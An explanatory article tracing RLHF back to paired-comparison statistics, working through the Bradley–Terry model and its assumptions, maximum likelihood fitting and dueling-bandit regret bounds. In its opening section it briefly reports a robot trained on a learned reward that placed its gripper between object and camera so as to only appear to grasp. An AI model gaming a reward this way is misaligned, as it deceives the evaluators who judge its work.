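# From Bradley–Terry models and preference-based reinforcement learning to RLHF

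## What is RLHF, and which ideas does its history rest on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. In its standard form, developers first fit a function that predicts those judgments and gives any output a score. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, but its central statistical model dates from 1952. By 2011, researchers were using preferences in place of rewards to train programs on small tasks.

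RLHF helps when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to put in a formula. Reinforcement learning ordinarily requires somebody to write a formula for how good each action is. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint work with DeepMind, gives the example of a backflip by a simulated robot, which it calls "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours writing a formula by hand. It multiplies the speed of the robot's backward rotation by one plus 0.3 times its height, with smaller terms for joint movement and backward drift. Somebody had to choose the 0.3, because the idea of a backflip does not determine it. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from a person's choices between pairs of short clips. The person made about 900 of these choices in under an hour.

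Summarization poses the same problem. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues call it a rough proxy for quality in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Imitating human summaries is also flawed, because the training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Imitation also requires good examples, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. A system that learns from demonstrations also has trouble outperforming the demonstrator.

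### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts. In this example, it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. At first the policy is more or less random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that have led to more reward.

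A trajectory is the record of alternating states and actions in one run, from start to end. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards counting for less, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. A trajectory segment is a short part of a trajectory, which a person can watch as a clip.

For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the policy is the model itself, since it assigns a probability to every possible reply. A run usually consists of one prompt and one reply, which together receive a single score.

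The designer of a thermostat can write its reward as a one-line formula. When nobody can write such a formula, RLHF uses a reward model, a learned function that takes a behaviour or a text and returns a numerical score. The agent learns from these scores, but they are only estimates based on a limited number of human judgments, and the reward model inherits whatever the judges missed. For example, OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

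The human feedback in RLHF also comes from a limited group of people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and the researchers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A person can give feedback on a summary by rating it, say 5 out of 7, or by comparing it with another summary and choosing the better one. A comparison needs no scale, so it avoids the problem that one reader's 5 may mean the same as another reader's 6. In the 2017 experiments described in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the evaluator saw two clips of one or two seconds each, with buttons for "left is better", "right is better", a tie and "can't tell".

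Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Their experiment on the two kinds of feedback used computed feedback instead of human raters, so it tested only how well a reward model learns from each. On simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither worked consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger when reward sizes vary widely.

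A comparison records which option won, but not how much better it was. A brilliant summary that beats a dreadful one leaves the same record as a good summary that beats a nearly identical one. The size of the gap has to be estimated from many comparisons. If people choose A over B nine times in ten, and A over C six times in ten, then B is probably further below A than C is. This works only because people's choices vary. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A reward model therefore has to treat each choice as partly a matter of chance.

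For language models, the standard pipeline has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has learned to continue text from the web and train it further on good example replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. People then compare the model's replies to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict these choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that comparing two replies is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model replies to further prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model.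 Without it, the language model can drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

This pipeline is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes current training as many rounds of several methods, including reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so no model of human preference is needed.

### Maximum likelihood

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, a general statistical method, which means choosing the model settings under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. That exact sequence has a probability of about 0.0010 if the coin is fair, and about 0.0022 if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. No other chance of heads gives the sequence a higher probability, so 70% is the maximum likelihood estimate.

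With comparisons, the data are people's choices between two items. The reward model scores both items, and a formula (nearly always the Bradley–Terry model of 1952) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first. Suppose people make three independent choices, and one candidate reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. Its likelihood is the product, 0.432. A candidate that gives each choice a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of only 0.125, so it fits worse. Training a reward model means adjusting the parameters of a neural network to raise this product over many thousands of choices. (In practice, the computer maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same best parameters and avoids multiplying thousands of small numbers.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes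 the procedure in an economist's terms, as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model in which the alternatives are trajectory segments.

Maximum likelihood finds the scores that best fit the comparisons already collected. Theorists use regret and sample complexity to study the separate questions of which pairs to show people and how many answers are enough.

### Regret, sample complexity and guarantees

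Regret is the total loss, over all rounds, from not having chosen the best option each time. Suppose a family orders two different pizzas every Friday from a menu of ten and records only which one is finished first. Each untested pizza risks a worse dinner, but a family that never experiments may never find its favourite. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives a common way to calculate regret. For each of the two options chosen, the loss is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and the round's regret is the average of the two losses. If the favourite would beat one of tonight's pizzas 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the family's regret grows by (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. Ordering the favourite twice adds no regret but gives the family no new information. A regret bound is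 an upper limit on total regret that holds either on average or with a stated probability.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The quality of the options tried along the way does not matter. Suppose a café owner wants to choose between two coffees for the coming year. She can run blind tastings, each of which costs her the same, and must decide when to stop. If tasters prefer the better coffee 60% of the time, 150 tastings are enough for the majority to favour it with a probability of at least 95%. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, 600 are enough, because halving the margin over an even split quadruples the number. Both figures follow from Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool in this field that limits how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true one. With many options, theorists often settle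 for one within a preset margin of the best.

In this literature, a guarantee is a bound proved under stated assumptions. For the coffees, the assumptions are that each tasting is independent of the others and that the probability of preferring the better coffee stays the same throughout. If the tasters confer or grow tired of coffee, the proof no longer applies, and 150 tastings may not be enough. Even when the assumptions hold, the result can still be wrong up to one time in twenty. The 150 tastings are also sufficient but may not be necessary, since a better proof or procedure might lower the number.

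### Three older fields, and what counts as survival

RLHF draws on three older bodies of work. Paired-comparison statistics estimates hidden scores from records of which item won against which, much as chess ratings estimate players' strength from their results. In dueling bandit problems, a learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins; researchers design rules for picking the pairs and prove bounds on regret or sample complexity. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaced the numerical reward with comparisons for agents that must choose a series of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011.

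The boundary between preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF is not clear. Christiano and colleagues used the term preference-based reinforcement learning in the 2017 paper that later authors cite as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider term because it can also include other feedback, such as corrections or comments in plain language. RLHF also shares mathematics with dueling bandits. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is commonly used for both.

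Problems that share a formula can still differ in important ways. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back through control theory and Bentham to a logic textbook of 1662, with an emphasis on what changed along the way. An engineer minimising a machine's energy use has a fixed target with a definite best value, whereas people's preferences drift over time and a model of them provides no such optimum. A result from one of the older fields therefore applies to RLHF only to the extent that its assumptions still hold.

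An idea from these fields counts as having survived into production if documents show that developers used it to train a model they then deployed. Citations and successful laboratory experiments are not enough. The evidence varies a great deal between models. In its announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, OpenAI says it trained the model with RLHF by the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. The InstructGPT paper is public, so the announcement documents quite a lot about ChatGPT's training. The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training recipe for its model Tülu 3, including a stage that uses about a million preference pairs.

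Closed commercial models are harder to assess. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex recent models have not published full details of their training, and Lambert and colleagues had already complained in 2023 that companies seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. A company's statement that it uses RLHF is good evidence for the general method, but it does not show which likelihood the company maximised or how it chose the pairs that people compared. A lack of publications about a technique is weak evidence that a company does not use it.

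## What does the Bradley–Terry model say, and what does it assume?

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each item a positive number, its strength. The probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 2 in two comparisons out of three. It is usually easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, the score sᵢ = ln vᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by vᵢ gives the same probability in terms of scores:

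P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function. It gives an item a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of 1 and 95% for a lead of 3. It never reaches 0% or 100%, so the weaker item always has some chance.

### Where the formula came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. He measured the distance between two specimens by how inconsistently observers judged them. He assumed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks the specimen with the higher impression. The closer together two specimens lie, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order.

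Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution. He insisted that this defined the scale and assumed nothing about the mind. But it can be tested, because a spacing that makes one specimen's impressions normal should also make the others' normal. In the full version of his law, each specimen has its own standard deviation, and the two impressions in a comparison can be correlated, since a judge in a generous mood may overrate both. His simplest version, Case V, removes many of these unknowns by giving every specimen the same standard deviation and setting the correlation to zero. A specimen that wins two thirds of the time then lies about 0.61 standard deviations above its rival.

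The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in chess tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. Counting wins is unfair there, because one player may have had weaker opponents. In a paper usually dated 1929, Zermelo proposed the ratio formula and fitted the strengths by maximum likelihood. The statistician Mark Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. He did prove that when every pair plays equally often, ranking the players by fitted strength gives the same order as counting their wins. In 1963 Bühlmann and Huber showed that no other model based on score differences has this property. Zermelo tried the method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924, and its winner, Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation. Statisticians then largely ignored the paper for about 25 years.

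Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 through work on taste tests. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) quotes two food researchers who called a numerical scale for scoring food a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between the average scores of two samples would shrink when they served a better third sample alongside. Tasting many samples also tires the palate. Asking tasters which of two samples is better reduces both problems, but the statistician then needs a way to turn their choices into ratings.

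In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that relates choices from larger menus to choices from smaller ones. For any smaller set containing an option, the probability of choosing that option from the full menu equals the probability that the choice falls within the smaller set, times the probability of choosing the option from the smaller set alone. If no choice between two options is certain, the axiom implies that every option has a strength, and that people choose it from any menu with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total strength. For a menu of two, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a menu of three with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The first option is twice as likely to be chosen as the second, as it would be if the third were missing.

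In 1959 the US Chess Federation also named a committee under the physicist Arpad Elo to revise its ratings. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) explains that a rating list may have to compare players who have never met, and that a single tournament is unreliable because performances vary. His system converts a difference in ratings into an expected result. The US federation began using it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Like Thurstone, Elo used the normal curve, and he discussed the logistic curve as an alternative. A common later version is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, in which a player rated d points higher wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points.

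### Deriving the formula from noisy impressions

Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the noise distribution is changed to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Suppose that on each occasion a person's impression of item i is Uᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ, and that the person picks the item with the higher impression. The noise terms εᵢ are independent, and each is at most x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ).

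The derivation is short if each impression is turned into a waiting time, Tᵢ = exp(−Uᵢ), so that the highest impression has the shortest wait. The chance that item i is still waiting at time t is

P(Tᵢ > t) = P(εᵢ < −ln t − sᵢ) = exp(−t·exp(sᵢ)) = exp(−vᵢt)

This is an exponential distribution with rate vᵢ, the same distribution that describes the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. Item i wins if its time comes first. The probability density for its time falling at t is vᵢexp(−vᵢt), and the chance that item j is still waiting then is exp(−vⱼt). Multiplying the two and integrating over all t from zero to infinity gives

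P(i beats j) = ∫ vᵢ exp(−(vᵢ + vⱼ)t) dt = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise gives Thurstone's Case V. In 1953, following a suggestion from R. A. Fisher, Bradley showed that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's formula with the logistic density gives the Bradley–Terry model. He added that this substitution is sufficient to justify the model but does not seem necessary. A good fit to paired comparisons is therefore poor evidence that people's impressions contain Gumbel noise.

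The choice of curve makes little practical difference. Suppose A beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, and Case V predicts 80.6%. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, you would need about 20,000 comparisons of A with C to get a 95% margin of error as small as the gap between these predictions. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two models give very similar results in applications. He preferred the Bradley–Terry model partly because statisticians had developed more extensions of it.

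### Fitting scores to comparisons

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times that item i beat item j. If the answers are independent, the log-likelihood to be maximised is a sum over all ordered pairs:

ℓ = Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Suppose people compare each pair of three summaries, A, B and C, 30 times. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. In total, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16.

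The slope of ℓ with respect to an item's score is the item's actual wins minus its expected wins under the current scores. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 satisfy this condition. They give A a 4/6 chance of beating B and a 4/5 chance of beating C, for 20 + 24 = 44 expected wins. B's expected total is 10 + 20 = 30, and C's is 10 + 6 = 16. The log-likelihood is about −53.2, compared with −62.4 if all three summaries had the same strength.

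A computer can find these strengths by a procedure that Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces back to Zermelo. It starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly applies the rule

new vᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. If the three summaries start out equal, the first pass gives 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 and the second gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1. Further passes approach 4 : 2 : 1. Each pass raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

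In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Both of those are 2 to 1 in this example, so the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1. The model fits perfectly because A beat C 24 times and lost 6. If A had beaten C only 20 times, no set of strengths could match all three results. The best-fitting strengths would predict about 18.4 wins for A over B, 18.4 for B over C and 21.6 for A over C. A standard chi-square test would not reject the model on these data, because 30 comparisons per pair are too few to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

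So far each item has had its own free score, which says nothing about an item that nobody has compared. The alternative is to calculate the score from measured features of the item. If xᵢ is a list of features and β is a list of weights, the score is sᵢ = β·xᵢ, and the model becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(β·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each comparison is one row of data, with the feature differences as inputs and whether i won as the outcome. There is no constant term, because a constant added to both scores would cancel. Suppose each factual error lowers a summary's score by 0.7, and each extra ten words raises it by 0.1. A summary with one error and 60 words then scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 higher than one with two errors and 80 words, which gives it a 62% chance of winning.

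Even the version with free scores is a logistic regression. Glickman writes it with one feature per player, set to 1 for the first player in a game, −1 for the second and 0 for everyone else. Statisticians used measured features long before RLHF. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley–Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the log-strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. The software paper *Bradley-Terry Models in R* fits the same kind of model with standard regression tools. In the simplest reward model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the features are the several thousand numbers that a language model uses to represent a prompt and a reply.

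### What comparisons leave undetermined

The likelihood contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing:

(sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the model's predictions. For example, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same predictions as strengths of 40, 20 and 10. To get a single set of strengths, the analyst has to add a convention. Hunter makes the strengths sum to 1, and Zermelo made them sum to 100 in his chess example. It is now common to make the scores, which are the logarithms of the strengths, sum to zero.

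A score therefore has no absolute meaning. Three excellent summaries and three terrible ones could produce the same 90 comparisons and the same fitted scores. Scores for language model replies are even less constrained, because people normally compare replies to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the probability of any of these comparisons. As a result, a reward model can rank two replies to the same question well, even though the difference between its scores for replies to unrelated questions means very little.

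Multiplying all the scores by a constant, however, changes the predictions. Doubling every score in the example would raise A's chance against B from 67% to 80%. The randomness in people's answers sets the scale of the scores. If the same judges became more careless, the fitted scores would move closer together even though the summaries had not changed.

Sometimes there is no finite estimate. Suppose C had lost all 60 of its comparisons. Lowering its score would make the record more probable, however low the score already was, so the likelihood would have no maximum. In 1957 Lester Ford gave the condition that prevents this. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, as Hunter explains, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. If one group won every comparison between the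 groups, its estimated lead would grow without limit. If no items were compared across the groups, the data would give no information about the distance between them.

Zermelo had already examined tournaments that fail this condition. He split them into parts that could be rated separately, and let the strength ratio between a dominated part and a dominant one go to zero. A Bayesian analysis avoids the difficulty by using a prior that makes extreme strengths unlikely.

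Ford's condition fails in a dataset where each pair of replies appears in a single comparison. If each reply had its own free score, fitting the model would push every winner's score infinitely far above its loser's. Computing scores from features helps because the same weights have to account for many comparisons. The scores can still diverge if some choice of weights ranks every observed pair correctly, because scaling up those weights would always improve the fit. The analyst then needs a penalty on large weights or a rule for stopping the fitting early.

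### What the model takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score that stays the same in every comparison and for every judge. Ten items form 45 pairs, so a model without this restriction would need 45 separate probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model needs only nine free parameters. The restriction makes it possible to estimate probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared, but the model can be wrong if one score per item doesn't fit the judges' actual preferences.

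One can test the restriction by comparing the fitted probabilities with the observed share of wins for each pair. Bradley did this for a taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product and found no reason to doubt the model. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced the judges whenever such an item appeared.

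Judges may also disagree with each other. In an example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, with five comparisons per pair. The first taster preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven. Pooled, their answers give the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, with little sign that diet matters. Analysed separately, the tasters have quite different preferences, and their disagreement accounts for most of the apparent effect of diet. With only 15 answers per taster, this is weak evidence about the diets, but it illustrates how an average score can describe neither person. Thurstone similarly thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

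The likelihood also treats the answers as independent, given the scores. Ninety comparisons from ninety people may contain much more information about the general public than ninety from one person, but the formula counts them equally. Fatigue, or a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer, would also break independence. The fitted scores may still be roughly right, but the analyst will usually be too confident in them. Zermelo's treatment of draws also leads to overconfidence. He suggested doubling all the wins and losses and counting each draw as one win and one loss, which, as Glickman notes, doubles the apparent sample size and makes the standard errors too small.

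Giving each item a single score also implies strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the worked example, A beats C 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the favorites in the other two pairs. Thurstone's Case V has the same property. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than transitivity alone, since it fixes A's exact win rate against C by multiplying the odds. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If each won 20 of 30 comparisons in that cycle, every item would have 30 wins overall, and the best fit would give them equal scores. People's preferences do not always satisfy these conditions.

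The model also assumes that the other available options don't affect a comparison between two items. In the taste tests that Bradley quoted, a better third sample changed the apparent gap between two others, and an effect like that could carry over into choices between pairs. Luce's axiom is a stronger assumption when people choose from more than two options. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and someone adds an almost identical copy of A. Under the axiom, B's share of choices falls from 2/7 to 2/11. But if people regard the two copies as the same thing, the copies should split A's old share, and B should still have 2/7.

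The basic formula also does not account for the order in which the items appear, and it does not allow ties. Hunter describes extensions for both. The extension for order multiplies the strength of the item in the favoured position, such as the team playing at home, by an extra parameter. In a 1967 extension by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two scores is smaller than a threshold, which the statistician estimates along with the strengths.

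### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings of three or more items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three items, the probability is

P(i first, j second, k third) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ + vₖ) × vⱼ / (vⱼ + vₖ)

Pendergrass and Bradley proposed this three-item version in 1960. The waiting times from the Gumbel derivation lead to the same formula. Item i finishes first with probability equal to its share of the total strength. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the race then starts afresh among the remaining items.

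If A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 4:2:1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%, and the reverse ranking has probability 1/21. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B sum to 2/3, the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, so the same strengths can describe both rankings and pairwise comparisons.

A ranking of three items implies the results of three pairwise comparisons, but it is not equivalent to three independent comparisons. If people judged the three pairs separately, with the same item strengths, about 18% of the sets of results would form a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain. Even among the sets without a cycle, the order A, B, C would occur about 43% of the time, against 38% under Plackett–Luce. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a ranking's pairs therefore gives a different likelihood from Plackett–Luce, and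 it counts one ranking as several separate judgments.

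## What did dueling bandits guarantee?

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't specify which pairs to compare. That choice matters when every comparison shows a real person two options, because both may be poor. Research on dueling bandits grew out of this problem in web search.

A search company may want to know which of several ranking functions, each sorting the same documents differently, its users prefer. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) explain why relevance grades and click rates are unsatisfactory measures. Hiring people to grade documents for relevance is expensive, and the grades don't reflect who is searching or why. Clicks are easy to collect, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant, so a ranking's click rate is a poor absolute rating of its quality.

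Interleaving uses clicks to compare two rankings. The search engine merges them into a single page of results and records which ranking's results the user clicks on. In a common version, it adds results in pairs, taking from each ranking the highest result not yet on the page, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each pair. The ranking whose results get more clicks wins. Both rankings have the same chance of filling the top positions, so users' tendency to click on top results favours neither.

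### The K-armed dueling bandit

In the ordinary bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of K machines and sees what it pays. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, conference version 2009, journal version 2012) removed the payout. In each round, the learner picks two of K options, or arms, and sees only which one wins the comparison, or duel. Arm i beats arm j with probability 1/2 + ε(i, j), where ε is the gap between them. These probabilities stay the same over time, and the outcomes are independent.

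Yue and colleagues defined two kinds of regret, both of which measure the chosen arms i and j against the best arm, b:

strong regret of a round = ε(b, i) + ε(b, j)

weak regret of a round = the smaller of ε(b, i) and ε(b, j)

Suppose the best arm, arm 1, beats arm 2 with probability 0.6 and arm 3 with probability 0.8. A duel between arms 2 and 3 adds 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. A duel between arms 1 and 3 adds 0.3 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Strong regret is zero only if the learner compares arm 1 with itself.

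Strong regret suits interleaved search, because the user has to read results from both rankings. Weak regret would suit a shop that shows two products to a customer who takes the better one. Later papers changed the definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable. For example, the average used earlier for the pizzas gives the duel between arms 2 and 3 a regret of 0.2, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues define strong regret by the larger gap, which makes it 0.3.

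Minimising regret is different from minimising the number of duels. Computer scientists already had efficient tournaments for finding the best of K items from noisy comparisons, but Yue and colleagues showed that these could have very high regret. Suppose two poor rankings each lose to the best one 90% of the time, and one beats the other 51% of the time. The Hoeffding calculation used for the coffees gives about 15,000 duels to tell with 95% confidence which of the two is better, and each duel would add 0.8 to the strong regret. Ten duels against the best ranking would be enough to rule out either of them. A learner that wants low regret should therefore avoid long matches between bad arms, even though it doesn't yet know which arms are bad.

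### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, runs many matches side by side. It requires the total number of rounds, T, in advance.

1. Pick one arm at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate once with every other remaining arm, then repeat, keeping a record of each match.
3. After t duels in a match, put a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/t) around the candidate's share of wins, with δ = 1/(TK²).
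4. If the whole interval lies above one half, drop the other arm.
5. If the whole interval lies below one half, drop the candidate. The arm that beat it becomes the new candidate, and all the records start again from zero.
6. When only one arm remains, play it against itself until round T.

With the three arms above and T = 10,000, the margin falls to 0.3 after about 127 duels and to 0.1 after about 1,141. If the first candidate is arm 1 and the win shares stay close to the true probabilities, arm 1 eliminates arm 3 at around the first point and arm 2 at around the second. The total strong regret is then about 127 × 0.3 + 1,141 × 0.1 = 152.

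Suppose instead that arm 3 is the first candidate. Arm 1 defeats it after about 127 duels, during which arm 3 has also played about 127 duels against arm 2. Arm 1 still needs 1,141 duels to eliminate arm 2, so the total regret is about 203. Running the matches side by side limits the regret from a bad candidate, because the candidate plays only until the first strong opponent has clearly beaten it.

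This first version has regret of order (K log K / ε) log T, where ε is the gap between the best two arms. The log K factor comes from the number of candidates. In the proof's worst case, the algorithm starts with the worst arm, and every better arm is equally likely to replace it. Even then, with 64 arms, the algorithm goes through only about six candidates on average.

A second version removes the extra factor by pruning. When a candidate loses, the algorithm also drops every arm that the candidate was leading, however narrowly. The new candidate has clearly beaten the old one, so an arm that was trailing the old one is very probably worse than the new one. Each time an arm faces a better candidate, it has at least an even chance of being behind when the round ends, so it plays at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 such matches on average. The expected regret, strong or weak, is then of order

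(K / ε) log T

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The arms must have a complete order from best to worst and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition from the previous section that a wider separation in the order can't make a win less likely. They must also satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality, under which the gap between the first and third of three arms is at most the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. In the example, the triangle inequality requires arm 2 to beat arm 3 at least 70% of the time, and transitivity allows at most 80%. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions, and here it gives about 73%.

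### Why logarithmic regret is a strong promise

With the same three arms, increasing the number of rounds from 10,000 to a million raises Interleaved Filter's estimated regret only from about 152 to about 214. Choosing pairs at random would give a regret of about 2,700 over 10,000 rounds and 267,000 over a million. Under a logarithmic bound, multiplying the number of rounds by 100 adds a fixed amount to the regret, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

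The logarithm appears because the learner needs more certainty as T grows. Committing to the wrong arm could add regret proportional to T, so the learner has to keep the chance of that mistake to about 1/T. For a gap of ε, that takes about log T / ε² duels. Each duel adds about ε of regret, which gives a total of about log T / ε per rival arm.

Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order across all such problems. The argument compares two problems, one in which arm 1 is best and one in which another arm j is best, with the remaining arms in the same order. Only duels involving j can distinguish them, and each gives very little information when the gap is small. To do well in both problems, a learner therefore needs at least about log T / ε² duels with j, even if j is inferior. Summing the regret over the inferior arms gives K log T / ε again.

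A learner choosing from a continuous range of ranking functions has a weaker guarantee. Yue and Joachims's algorithm for this case compares the current function with a nearby one in a random direction, and steps toward the nearby one if it wins. They assumed that hidden scores determine the probabilities of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model, though the function that converts scores to probabilities need not be logistic. Their bound on regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), so 100 times as many rounds multiply it by about 32.

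Logarithmic regret is measured against the best available ranking, so if all the rankings are bad, the algorithm will settle on the least bad one with little regret. The bound also grows as the gap between the best two rankings shrinks, and it holds only if users' preferences never change.

### RUCB and its evidence

In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) replaced the assumption of a complete order with a much weaker one, that some arm (the Condorcet winner) beats each of the others more than half the time. The other arms can form cycles. Their algorithm, RUCB, also doesn't need to know the horizon T. Restarting Interleaved Filter with longer and longer horizons would avoid that requirement too, but the regret bound would grow to order (log T)².

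RUCB keeps an optimistic estimate of every arm's chance against every other:

uᵢⱼ = (wins of i over j) / nᵢⱼ + √(α ln t / nᵢⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of duels between the two arms, t is the current round and α controls how much the algorithm explores. An arm is a potential champion if its optimistic estimate is at least one half against every rival. If only one arm qualifies, RUCB marks it as the presumed best. In later rounds, RUCB picks the marked arm as champion half the time and otherwise chooses at random among the other potential champions. RUCB removes the mark as soon as the arm stops qualifying.

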